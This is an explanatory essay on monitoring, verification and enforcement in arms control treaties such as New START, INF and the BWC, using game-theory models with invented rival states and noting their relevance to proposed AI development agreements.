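# Verification and enforcement in arms control and AI governance: can restraint hold without a central enforcer?

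## Monitoring, verification and enforcement as separate tasks

In arms control, states agree to limit, reduce or give up weapons, usually by treaty. The best-known agreements cover nuclear missiles, the spread of nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons, and similar agreements have now been proposed for AI development. Under any such agreement, a state that keeps its promise while a rival secretly breaks it may end up weaker than if it had never signed. Each party therefore wants to know whether the others are keeping their word, and what it can do if they are not.

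New START, which capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. This left the two countries with no bilateral limit on these weapons for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) pointed out in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

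### Four steps and an invented violation

*Witness for the Prosecution*, by Ifft, a retired US State Department official, defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification as judging whether a party is meeting it. This is narrower than the everyday use of "verification", which covers everything from satellite photographs to accusations of cheating. If the judgement is unfavourable, the third step is a finding of non-compliance, in which a government or a body empowered by the treaty states that a party has broken a particular obligation. Enforcement comes last, and means imposing penalties on the violator, or withholding benefits, to deter a breach or end it.

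Writers divide these tasks differently. Ifft counts the political judgement as part of verification. So does Woolf (2011) in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress that divides the process into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Analysis there means sorting and comparing the data, and evaluation means deciding whether they amount to a violation, which Woolf calls an essentially political process. It helps to keep analysis and evaluation separate because different people do them. Analysts work from images and measurements, while ministers also have to consider allies and budgets. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, uses "enforcement" more broadly, to include legal and technical help for states that are struggling to comply. Such help matters a good deal in practice, but it has little effect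 on a rival that intends to cheat.

Suppose two rivals, Arden and Borland, have each agreed to have no more than 100 launchers for long-range missiles and to keep every launcher at a base on an agreed list. In March a Borland satellite photographs eight concrete shafts in a valley where Arden has listed no base. This is monitoring, and Borland has not yet established whether the pictures show a violation.

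Borland's analysts spend the spring on verification. They measure the shafts, compare them with silos at known bases and look for roads wide enough for a missile transporter. The list of bases makes their work easier because a single launcher at an unlisted place is a breach, so they do not have to count every launcher in Arden. Woolf calls this sort of supporting rule a collateral constraint. By June the analysts think it very likely that the shafts are missile launchers, though they cannot rule out a site for launching satellites.

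Their opinion does not commit anybody. Borland's government raises the matter in a joint commission, Arden's delegates reply that the shafts belong to a space programme, and Borland's ministers argue over whether to believe them. In September the ministers announce that Arden has violated the treaty. This is Borland's finding of non-compliance, and Arden rejects it.

Enforcement comes next. Borland can build extra launchers, cut off trade, give notice that it is leaving the treaty, or send a stern note and do nothing more. Suppose Arden will have missiles in the shafts by December, after which a response would no longer help. The response window, the time between detecting a violation and the point where responding becomes useless, was nine months long, and Borland has spent six of those months reaching a decision.

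The traditional American test of a treaty takes this last problem into account. According to Woolf, the United States has regarded a treaty as effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Eight launchers on top of 100 might not change the military balance, and Ifft separates violations that could change it from slips, such as late or incomplete data, and from breaches that become important only because politicians or the press take them up. As for timing, a sharper satellite image might have helped Borland's analysts in June, but it would have done little for the ministers in September if they held back for fear of a quarrel with Arden.

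### Who can compel a state

Within a country, particular officials are responsible for enforcement. A tax office finds undeclared income, a court rules on it, and a bailiff can seize property without the debtor's consent. Dunworth notes that the international system has no supreme body with authority to impose sanctions on states that break their treaties.

The UN Security Council comes closest to being a central enforcer. It can act against threats to international peace and security, and its decisions bind states. Ifft observes that the decisions of the organisations that run arms control treaties do not. But the Council acts only when enough of its members agree, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. The International Court of Justice is weaker in this field because it can hear a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands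 filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states, arguing that they had failed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. By Dunworth's account, only the United Kingdom both belonged to the relevant treaty and had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. The court dismissed that case too, because it found that there had been no real dispute between the two states when the Marshall Islands filed it.

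Agreements between states can rest on one of three arrangements. The first is a central enforcer, a body with the authority and the means to compel the parties. The Security Council has occasionally come close to this role, for example when it created special commissions to investigate and eliminate Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

Far more often, each party has to decide for itself how to respond, which is decentralised enforcement. International law permits some such responses. When France, in the American view, broke an agreement on air services, the United States stopped French planes from landing, and a tribunal found that it had been entitled to do so. Between two nuclear powers, the equivalent is to build what the treaty forbids or to leave the treaty. These responses are harder to use in a treaty with many members. Dunworth suggests that the law against reprisals may rule out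 some responses in kind, and a state that answered a chemical attack with chemical weapons could hardly claim to uphold the ban. Leaving the treaty is also a clumsy punishment, because the state that leaves takes back its promise to members that have done nothing wrong.

The remaining possibility is no enforcement, where a breach comes to light but nobody responds because they lack the means or the will. This is common with minor breaches. Ifft complained that many states failed to file the declarations that the chemical and biological weapons treaties require, and that governments treated this with "benign neglect."

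A reader often cannot tell from a treaty's text whether its parties will enforce it. *Some Thoughts on Modern Arms Control Challenges* (Ford, 2021) explains that treaties do not usually set out what should follow a violation, because a serious enough breach tends to release the other party from its own obligations. The response then depends on what that party chooses to do, which is why the strategist Fred Iklé asked as early as 1961 what comes after detection.

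### Deterring cheats and reassuring the rest

Verification has two purposes, which depend on enforcement to different degrees. The more familiar one is deterrence. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says that a verification system need not be perfect to deter. A government considering cheating can never be sure that it will escape notice, or for how long, and it is even less sure when the other side can combine several sources of information. The handbook adds that verification can do little to deter a state that does not mind getting caught and is ready to bear the consequences.

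The other purpose is reassurance. Inspections and data exchanges let a state that is keeping the agreement show its rivals repeatedly that it is doing so, which gives them less reason to arm as a precaution. Woolf quotes two US senators who valued the 1991 START treaty, a predecessor of New START, partly for this reason. Richard Lugar warned that losing the treaty would increase the potential for distrust, and Jon Kyl said that each country would lose information about the other's nuclear forces.

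One missile in the wrong place can prove a violation, but no number of clean inspections can prove that none is hidden elsewhere. Ifft therefore advises international organisations to be careful about certifying compliance, even where they would know enough to declare a violation. UNIDIR also warns that a cheating state may use the verification system to obtain a "clean bill of health".

Ford argues that there is little point in good verification, or even in a treaty, if a government is unwilling to act on a violation. This seems right when dealing with a determined cheat, but it is less convincing for ordinary members of the large treaties. Dunworth points out that most of these states have never held the weapons in question and pose no security risk. They can benefit from seeing one another comply even if nobody punishes violations. That benefit is fragile, because if inspectors find a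 serious breach and nothing happens, the same openness shows other states that cheating goes unpunished. Dunworth cites research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who argue that publicity about violations can weaken a regime.

### Six agreements compared

Under the main bilateral agreements, each side watches the other and no third party judges compliance. SALT I, the first US–Soviet limit on offensive nuclear missiles, relied on national technical means, meaning each state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Under its text, the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the parties took compliance questions to a Standing Consultative Commission set up by the companion *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1972). The commission was a forum for discussion and could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987)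 and New START, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), added inspections on the other side's territory but kept the same kind of commission. In *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) concluded that the prospects of resolving disputes under such treaties often depended on politics rather than technique.

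The multilateral treaties are less uniform. According to Ifft, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Both organisations can refer serious cases to the United Nations. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no comparable organisation, but Dunworth notes that any member may complain to the Security Council.

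| Agreement | What it limits | Who observes | Who judges | Who may respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Freezes fixed land-based intercontinental missile launchers; caps submarine launchers at 710 (US) and 950 (Soviet) | Each side, by national technical means | Each government, after talks in the joint commission | The other party, which may withdraw at six months' notice |
| INF (1987) | Bans ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Each side, by national technical means and, for 13 years, inspections | Each government, after talks in the joint commission | The other party, which may withdraw at six months' notice |
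| New START (2010, expired 2026) | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | Each side, by national technical means and up to 18 inspections a year | Each government, after talks in the joint commission | The other party, which may withdraw at three months' notice |
| NPT (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons to further states | IAEA inspectors; states by their own means | IAEA Board of Governors, on safeguards only | Security Council; individual states |
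| CWC (1993) | Bans developing, making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons | OPCW inspectors; states by their own means | OPCW Executive Council and the conference of members | The conference; Security Council; individual states |
| BWC (1972) | Bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons | No inspectorate; states by their own means | Each state; the Security Council after a complaint | Security Council; individual states |

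The INF Treaty combined strong verification with weak enforcement. Each side could carry out up to 185 inspections of missile bases and support sites over 13 years, and could continuously monitor the gates of one of the other's missile plants. But the treaty set no penalty for cheating. A party that discovered a violation could call a meeting of the treaty's commission and, if that failed, withdraw, which would also free the violator from the treaty's limits.

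The BWC has the opposite imbalance, with enforcement stronger than verification, at least on paper. States can take a complaint straight to the UN Security Council, the one body that can bind them, but there is no inspectorate to supply evidence. Ifft records that the United States pulled out of long-running talks on a verification protocol in 2001. Strong enforcement based on weak evidence is also dangerous, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed when the weapons the United States had alleged were not found.

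Governments have accepted little verification when they expected little trouble. Ford recalls that the George W. Bush administration saw no need for additional verification measures in the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which it concluded when relations with Russia were friendlier. Theorists disagree about the harder case, in which states distrust each other. Dunworth contrasts a rational-actor school, which holds that states comply only when compliance directly serves their interests, with a normative school that gives weight to reputation and to officials' commitment to the rules. On the rational-actor view, a state that expects no penalty has no reason to fear better satellite monitoring, though the normative view allows that exposure might still hurt it.

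Two parties may both prefer mutual restraint to both arming, even though each would gain by arming in secret while the other held back. Suppose neither trusts the other's word and no higher authority can compel either one. For observation to sustain restraint between them, how likely must it be that a violation is discovered in time, what must the other party then be able and willing to do, and how much must the violator stand to lose from exposure alone?

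## How the threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement

Game theorists study these questions with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that every year Arden and Borland, the invented rivals with the missile treaty, each choose whether to restrain their missile programme or race. If both show restraint, each gets 3 points (R, the reward). If both race, each gets 1 (P, the punishment). If one races in secret while the other shows restraint, the one that races gets 5 (T, the temptation) and the other gets 0 (S, the sucker's payoff).

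In a single year, Arden does better by racing whatever Borland does, because it gets 5 points instead of 3 if Borland holds back and 1 instead of 0 if Borland races. The same is true for Borland, so both race and get 1 point each, although both would have preferred the 3 points they would get if both held back. Any other point values ranked in the same order would produce this dilemma, but the results below depend on the exact values.

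When governments deal with each other repeatedly, each can lose future cooperation by breaking an agreement. Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, argue that cooperation between states depends on how far their interests overlap, how many states are involved, and how much weight they give to the future. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, illustrates the threat of retaliation with spy satellites. Each side leaves the other's satellites alone because it expects to lose its own if it attacks.

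The weight on the future is called the discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, a point next year counts for 0.9 of a point today, and a point the year after for 0.81. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the relationship will end. A steady 3 points a year is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, or 30 when δ is 0.9.

### How likely detection must be

Suppose both governments follow a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger: they show restraint until a violation is discovered, then race forever. If Arden cheats for a year, Borland has probability q of finding out before the next year begins. For now, we assume there are no false alarms.

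By cheating for one year Arden gains T − R. If Borland finds out, Arden gets P instead of R in every later year, a loss worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Arden suffers that loss with probability q, so cheating does not pay as long as

T − R ≤ qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

Solving for q gives the lowest detection probability that will sustain restraint:

q ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ) / [δ(R − P)].

With the points above, T − R and R − P are both 2, and the condition shrinks to q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

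| δ | Gain from cheating once | Loss if detected | Lowest q that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 18 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Quite poor monitoring can deter a patient government, because cheating would risk 18 points to win 2. At δ = 0.5 Borland has to catch every violation, and below that even perfect detection would not deter Arden. Arden cannot get around the condition by cheating every year until Borland notices, because it faces the same odds each year, and a bet that is bad in the first year is still bad in the second.

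Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proved this condition for any number of players and checked the proof by computer. If the condition fails, no other rule based on public information can sustain full restraint either, provided a violator can always secure at least what it would get in a general race. Dasdan applies the framework to AI development, but nobody has measured δ or the detection probabilities there, so the figures in the table show how the terms trade off and can't be used to estimate how much monitoring a real treaty needs. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a more general limit on incentives, which also depends jointly on patience and the precision of monitoring.

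Fearon models detection as a delay. The other side eventually detects every violation, but the violator enjoys the higher payoff until the other side responds. With Arden's payoffs and a δ of 0.9 a year, restraint holds if the delay is no longer than about six and a half years. With a δ of 0.6, the limit is about 16 months.

Patience can also delay an agreement. In Fearon's model, two states must first settle on one of two possible deals, and each holds out for the one it prefers. The more they care about the future, the more each values getting its preferred deal and the longer it holds out. States that could easily enforce an agreement may therefore take a very long time to reach one. States that expect any deal to collapse have no reason to negotiate seriously, so the treaties on record probably come from cases where monitoring and enforcement looked manageable.

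### Detection without a response

Now suppose Borland detects every violation but always continues to restrain itself. Arden can race every year and collect 5 points a year instead of 3, which at δ = 0.9 is worth a total of 50 rather than 30. Even cheating for a single year raises Arden's total to 32. Better satellites would make no difference, since q is already 1.

Arden's restraint depends on the chance that Borland will both notice a violation and respond to it. At δ = 0.9 this combined chance has to reach 11 per cent. Perfect detection with an 11 per cent chance of a response is enough, as is a 22 per cent chance of detection with a 50 per cent chance of a response. At δ = 0.6 Borland would have to answer two violations in three even if it saw them all. Observation alone therefore cannot sustain restraint in this model unless exposure itself lowers the violator's payoff by at least 2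 points. Between patient rivals, however, a fairly weak prospect of retaliation is enough.

The response must also leave the cheater worse off. Suppose Borland's industry is so weak that Arden still gets 2.5 points a year when both sides race. The required q at δ = 0.9 then rises from 0.11 to 0.44. If Arden gets 3 or more in an open race, no level of detection deters it. Fearon similarly finds that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms has more reason to break them, especially if it can do well without a deal.

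### Alarms when nobody has cheated

Real monitoring also produces mistakes. Downs, Rocke and Siverson's *Arms Races and Cooperation* lists imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control among the uncertainties that complicate arms races. Borland may mistake a space centre for a missile base, or an Arden commander may do something the government never ordered.

Suppose that in any year when both sides restrain, there is a 5 per cent chance that a false alarm sets off permanent racing. After 20 years, there is a 64 per cent chance that the agreement has collapsed without anybody cheating. At δ = 0.9, this risk reduces the agreement's value to each side from 3 points a year to the equivalent of a steady 2.38.

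False alarms also weaken deterrence. Arden has less to lose by cheating, because the agreement may well collapse anyway, and some of the risk of punishment hangs over it even when it behaves. If f is the yearly chance of a false alarm, the condition becomes

q ≥ f + (T − R)(1 − δ + δf) / [δ(R − P)],

where q is now the total chance of an alarm in a year when Arden cheats. At δ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the required q is 0.21, almost double the earlier figure. At δ = 0.6 it rises from 0.67 to 0.77.

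The standard treatment of this problem comes from the economics of cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that have secretly agreed to limit production and keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, so it cannot tell whether a fall in price is due to cheating or weak demand. When the price drops below an agreed trigger, every firm raises its output for a fixed period and then returns to the cartel's terms.

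In the model, price wars break out even though no firm ever cheats. The firms know that weak demand caused the low prices, but they still carry out the punishment, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would be profitable at other times. Green and Porter thought the model fitted American rail freight in the 1880s quite well. In their worked example, which uses figures close to Porter's estimates for that industry, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. They concluded that repeated price wars need not mean that a cartel is failing. Treaties may be similar, in that a temporary suspension could help an agreement survive.

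Shorter punishments help because mistakes then do less damage. Suppose δ is still 0.9, the false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent, and Borland's chance of catching a real violation, q, is 0.5. Four years of racing before a return to restraint are then enough to deter Arden, but three are not. The agreement is worth 2.73 points a year instead of 2.38. If q rises to 0.8, two years of racing are enough and the agreement is worth 2.84 points a year. Better detection helps here mainly because it allows a milder penalty.

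This comparison assumes that the parties can't change what triggers the alarm. If they can choose how much evidence should trigger punishment, the advice may be the reverse. Pearce argued in 1992 that acting on weaker evidence and punishing less severely is generally less efficient, because weak evidence is a less reliable way to distinguish good behaviour from bad (the passage is reproduced in the 2010 blog post *green porter model and aps1986*). On that view, Borland should ignore ambiguous photographs and respond harshly when an inspector finds a missile. This is useful only if such strong evidence is likely to turn up when Arden cheats. If Borland can expect only blurred photographs, a short penalty is safer.

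### Tests and second chances

Players can also wait for evidence to accumulate before they punish. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) studied games in which the players agree to randomise between actions in fixed proportions. A single action then can't show that a player has broken the agreement, though a long run of suspicious ones may. Each player keeps testing whether the others' record fits the agreement, and switches to permanent punishment once a test indicates that it doesn't. The paper compares this with financial auditing and with anti-doping programmes, which follow an athlete's blood values over time.

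Capitaine and colleagues offer two versions. In the first, the players run a continuous test that keeps the chance of ever punishing an innocent party below a chosen limit. By contrast, a test with a 5 per cent error rate every year would almost certainly make a mistake eventually. But the proof covers only violators that cheat in a steady pattern, so Arden might escape by cheating in bursts. The second version tests the record in separate blocks. It covers any pattern of cheating and makes the threat of punishment credible at every stage, but it does not limit the chance of a false punishment over the whole game. Both results assume very patient players.

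People in laboratory experiments tend to tolerate a hostile move that may have been a mistake. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a seven in eight chance after each round that the game would continue. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one intended move in eight, and players could not tell whether a partner's hostile move was deliberate. Where the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, players still cooperated 63 to 77 per cent of the time immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors. The successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection, and many of them returned to cooperation after a punishment. The paper's entry in FORRT's database of replications records one repeat of the experiment, which succeeded.

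Governments have more at stake than these players, who earned $22 on average, and they may not all see the same evidence. In the experiment, both players always saw the same moves, just as the firms in a cartel see the same price, but Borland's satellite images are secret. If Borland starts building missiles after a false alarm, Arden may mistake this punishment for a violation. Capitaine and colleagues note that such private and possibly conflicting signals make it harder for players to coordinate. Borland can use a joint commission to say what it thinks it has seen before it acts.

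### Whether the threat is believable

Retaliation hurts Borland too, since it gets 1 point a year in a race and 3 under the agreement. The threat is still credible in one respect, because if Borland expects Arden to keep racing, it gets 1 point by racing and nothing by holding back. Green and Porter rely on the same logic, because their firms punish by returning to ordinary competition, which no firm has a reason to leave on its own. A trade embargo or a military strike, by contrast, may leave the punisher worse off than doing nothing, so a government needs some further reason to carry it out.

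Even the threat to race weakens if the two sides can talk. If Arden is caught cheating, it can apologise and propose a fresh start. At δ = 0.9, Borland would then have to choose between a renewed agreement worth 30 points and a permanent race worth 10, and would be tempted to accept. If Arden foresees this, the threat no longer deters it from cheating.

Shorter punishments reduce this temptation, because Borland loses about 7 points from four years of racing, compared with 20 from a permanent race. Borland could also offer to forgive Arden if Arden destroyed more launchers than it had secretly built, and race only if Arden refused. Borland would then gain from enforcing the agreement, and a refusal would be much easier to observe than the original violation.

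### When one breakout ends the game

All these calculations assume that Borland can still retaliate after Arden has cheated. Suppose instead that Arden attempts a breakout. If Borland notices in time, both sides race from then on. If it does not, Arden wins an advantage that Borland can never undo, and collects 5 points a year for good. Restraint is the better choice for Arden only if

3 ≥ q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5,

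which means that q must be at least 0.5.

The discount factor has dropped out because a patient government values both lasting restraint and lasting dominance more highly, so patience no longer favours the agreement. The required q, the share of attempts Borland must catch in time, rises steeply with the value of dominance. It is 78 per cent if dominance is worth 10 points a year and 98 per cent if dominance is worth 100.

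Borland's fear of being exploited also matters. The detection condition covers only the rival's temptation to cheat, so it leaves out S, the payoff to a state that restrains while its rival cheats. But *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) lists limited harm from being exploited among the things that make cooperation more likely, along with each side's expectation that the other will cooperate. If a successful breakout would mean conquest, Borland may not accept even a 2 per cent chance of missing it, and may start racing first. A delay of six and a half years would then be far too long, because Borland has to act within the response window, whether the danger is a missile force or a decisive lead in AI.

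A known final round also undermines the threat of retaliation. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides race then. Because they will race in the last round anyway, neither has anything to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A treaty's expiry date is less dangerous than this suggests, because the parties usually remain rivals afterwards and may want another agreement.

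### Punishment among many parties

In a two-party agreement, Borland knows who cheated and who has to respond. Axelrod and Keohane pointed out that in larger groups, it is harder to identify the violator, retaliate against it alone, and give anyone enough reason to retaliate.

If the members of a large treaty all go back to racing after any alarm, false alarms will often end their restraint. When each member has an independent 5 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm in a given year, a group of ten has a 40 per cent chance of at least one, and a group of fifty has a 92 per cent chance. The group could wait for several alarms before acting, but then one member's cheating would rarely determine whether the group acts.

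In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) show how severe this problem is, using a model in which each player's conduct is subject to random error. Collective punishment can sustain cooperation only if the players' patience grows exponentially with the size of the group, which Sugaya and Wolitzky regard as impossible in practice. Penalties aimed at individuals work much better, but the information the group needs still grows roughly in proportion to its membership. Random audits that publicly reveal what particular members have done come close to the best any monitoring system can achieve.

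Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of a large group that sustains an agreement is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 producers. It monitors their sales and can have syrup impounded, impose fines, take legal action and, ultimately, seize a farm. But it does so with the government's approval, in a country with courts and police.

States have to punish violations themselves, and each would rather leave it to the others. Suppose any one of ten states could deter future violations by imposing sanctions. The state that did so would lose 2 points, but all ten would gain 1 point each from the deterrence. The group would gain 8 points overall, even though the state that acted would end up 1 point worse off. Unless the states arrange to share the loss or reward the one that acts, all ten may see the violation clearly and wait for another to respond.

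## When being observed is enough by itself

The calculations so far assumed that a state's best outcome is to race while its rival holds back, but some governments don't want that. Missiles cost money and frighten neighbours, so a government that mainly worries about falling behind would rather not build them, provided its rival isn't building them either. The case for relying on observation is strongest between governments like these.

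### When the best answer to restraint is restraint

Suppose Arden and Borland now each get 4 points a year if both show restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for showing restraint alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Arden did better by racing no matter what Borland did. With these payoffs, Arden does best by matching Borland, so its choice depends on what it expects Borland to do.

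If Arden believes that Borland will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p to Arden. Racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is the better choice as long as

4p ≥ 1 + 2p,

which means that p must be at least 0.5. Arden will hold back once it is at least 50 per cent confident that Borland will too, and Borland does not have to threaten it. Even if Borland promised never to retaliate, Arden would lose a point a year by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma it would have gained 2.

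But as in the prisoner's dilemma, neither side gains by being the only one to stop racing. Two governments that would both prefer restraint can therefore arm against each other for decades. Promises do little to help, because even if Borland plans to race, it gets 3 points instead of 1 when Arden holds back. So it has a reason to promise restraint whatever it intends.

Monitoring can give rivals confidence in each other's restraint when promises cannot. Suppose Arden is only 40 per cent confident that Borland is not racing, and therefore plans to race. Arden's analysts raise an alarm in half of the years when Borland is racing, and in one year in twenty when it is not. After one year without an alarm, Arden's confidence should rise to 56 per cent, and after two to 71 per cent, assuming that Borland goes on as before. Rather poor monitoring is then enough to prevent an arms race, provided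 that Borland can also monitor Arden, because it needs the same evidence.

Monitoring has to be more accurate when distrust is deep. If Arden starts out only 10 per cent confident that Borland is holding back, a single quiet year is enough to persuade it to do the same only if its analysts would have caught a racing Borland about 89 per cent of the time. A false alarm can also undo many quiet years. If Arden is 80 per cent confident, another quiet year raises its confidence to 88 per cent, but an alarm that year lowers it to 29 per cent, and Arden starts racing although it would have preferred not to.

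The 50 per cent threshold depends on how badly a state suffers when it alone holds back. If that outcome is worth −8 points instead of 0, because it could mean defeat in a war, Arden has to be 90 per cent confident that the other state will hold back before it does so itself. Even governments that both want mutual restraint may therefore need very good monitoring.

### Telling the two games apart

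Which game a state is in depends on whether it would race if its rival were certain to hold back and never respond. Official statements seldom settle this. A state in either game wants to race when its rival does, so a government that promises to match any build-up could have either set of preferences.

How a state behaves when others can barely observe it is better evidence of which game it is playing. The Soviet Union ran a large secret germ-weapons programme after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, even though the United States had already renounced such weapons. That looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma. A government that gives up weapons before its rival has agreed to anything looks more like a player in an assurance game. Willingness to accept inspectors is weaker evidence. A state that wants mutual restraint gains by showing that it is holding back, but it may refuse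 inspectors to protect unrelated secrets, and a state that is cheating may let them in if it is confident they won't find what it has hidden.

In some agreements, nobody has a reason to cheat. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the examples of common rules for handling emergencies at sea and for notifying other states of a nuclear accident. A state might have preferred different rules, but once the others follow these, it gains nothing by ignoring them. Downs adds that game theory cannot be used to determine how common such agreements are compared with prisoner's dilemmas. That is an empirical question, and political scientists have argued about it since the early 1990s.

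### The managerial school and its critics

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, made the most influential case for doing without sanctions. They argued that states mostly keep their treaties and seldom break them on purpose. The treaty may be ambiguous, the state may lack the money or officials to carry it out, or social and economic conditions may have changed faster than expected. They favoured consultation, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. They thought punishment was costly, hard to target, and likely to start a cycle of retaliation over minor breaches.

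They also argued that the risk of discovery could deter deliberate cheating. In a passage quoted in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), they wrote that a high probability of discovery reduces the expected benefits of cheating and "would thus deter violation regardless of the prospect of sanctions." This is plausible if the benefit depends on secrecy, as it does with a hidden missile force. But discovery makes such a force less valuable mainly because the other side can respond by moving its own forces or building more. Downs and colleagues likewise think transparency in general matters almost entirely because of the reaction it provokes.

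Downs and colleagues' main objection concerns the evidence. They accept that compliance is generally good and punishment is rare, but they compare the managerial argument to the reasoning of a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals and then counts its mistakes. She hears very few and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, unaware that the orchestra has switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to break.

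Difficulty in the orchestra comparison corresponds to what Downs and colleagues call depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. As the agreed cut gets larger, both countries benefit more from keeping the agreement, but the gain from secretly breaking it grows faster. With a discount factor of 0.95, a 5 per cent cut holds if a violation brings two periods of high tariffs on both sides, while the deepest sustainable cut, 37.19 per cent, requires a threat of high tariffs forever. Both countries would gain from an even larger cut, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

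Arms control offers some support. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. SALT II, signed in 1979, cut launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, as both sides already planned. The INF Treaty and the 1991 START treaty went much deeper and set out no penalties, so they look like counterexamples. Downs and colleagues reply that the political system behind the earlier Soviet build-up was disappearing, so nobody can say how many missiles Moscow would have kept without the treaties. That may be right, but it makes their theory hard to test, because any deep agreement without penalties could be explained by a change in preferences.

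Their naval example is harder to reconcile with the managerial school. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was unusually ambitious, and the parties broke it repeatedly. One Japanese and one Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and neither vague drafting nor a shortage of officials can explain that excess. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from acting on the ones it knew about.

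Downs later looked for the link between depth and enforcement in 50 environmental agreements the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions, or nothing stronger than non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify, and ten named specific sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law. He and two colleagues scored each agreement on the strength of its enforcement and on its depth, which they measured by how much states' behaviour had changed since signing. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74.

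This is a strong relationship, but Downs called the depth scores "admittedly crude". A larger problem is that they record changes that had already happened. Strong enforcement may have made an agreement deep, or states that cared a lot about a problem may have both changed their behaviour and written stricter rules. The scores also describe provisions on paper, which states may never use. Downs fairly replies that an effective penalty will seldom be needed, so its rare use is not evidence that it is irrelevant. But by the same reasoning, a treaty whose penalties go unused doesn't prove either school right.

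He also doubted that the causes the managerial school considered innocent always were. Negotiators may leave a clause vague because they could not agree on it, or because they want an excuse later. A ministry may lack inspectors because its government prefers to spend the money elsewhere.

Antonia Chayes herself became more cautious. In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Chayes (2006) noted that the parties to the Cold War treaties committed few violations, but she described their commitments as shallow and said nuclear forces contributed far more to deterrence than verification did. She thought reassurance still held some promise, though small weapons and materials with civilian uses would require much more intrusive inspection, and states would get less reassurance from it than the superpowers had. She was doubtful about deterrence after discovery, and returned to Iklé's question of what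 comes after detection.

### Agreements with and without penalties in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can compare similar groups with and without penalties, which is hard to do with treaties because they don't come in matched pairs. *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports experiments in which students, in groups of eight, each received 25 tokens a round. They could invest the tokens at a safe fixed return or in a shared resource that, like a fishery, paid well at first and badly once the group had put in too much. Each player gained by investing a little more in the shared resource than was good for the group.

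The experimenters then varied whether players could talk and whether they could pay a fee to fine one another.

| What players could do | Share of the resource's maximum net yield | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | – |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once and choose to allow fines | 93% | 90% |

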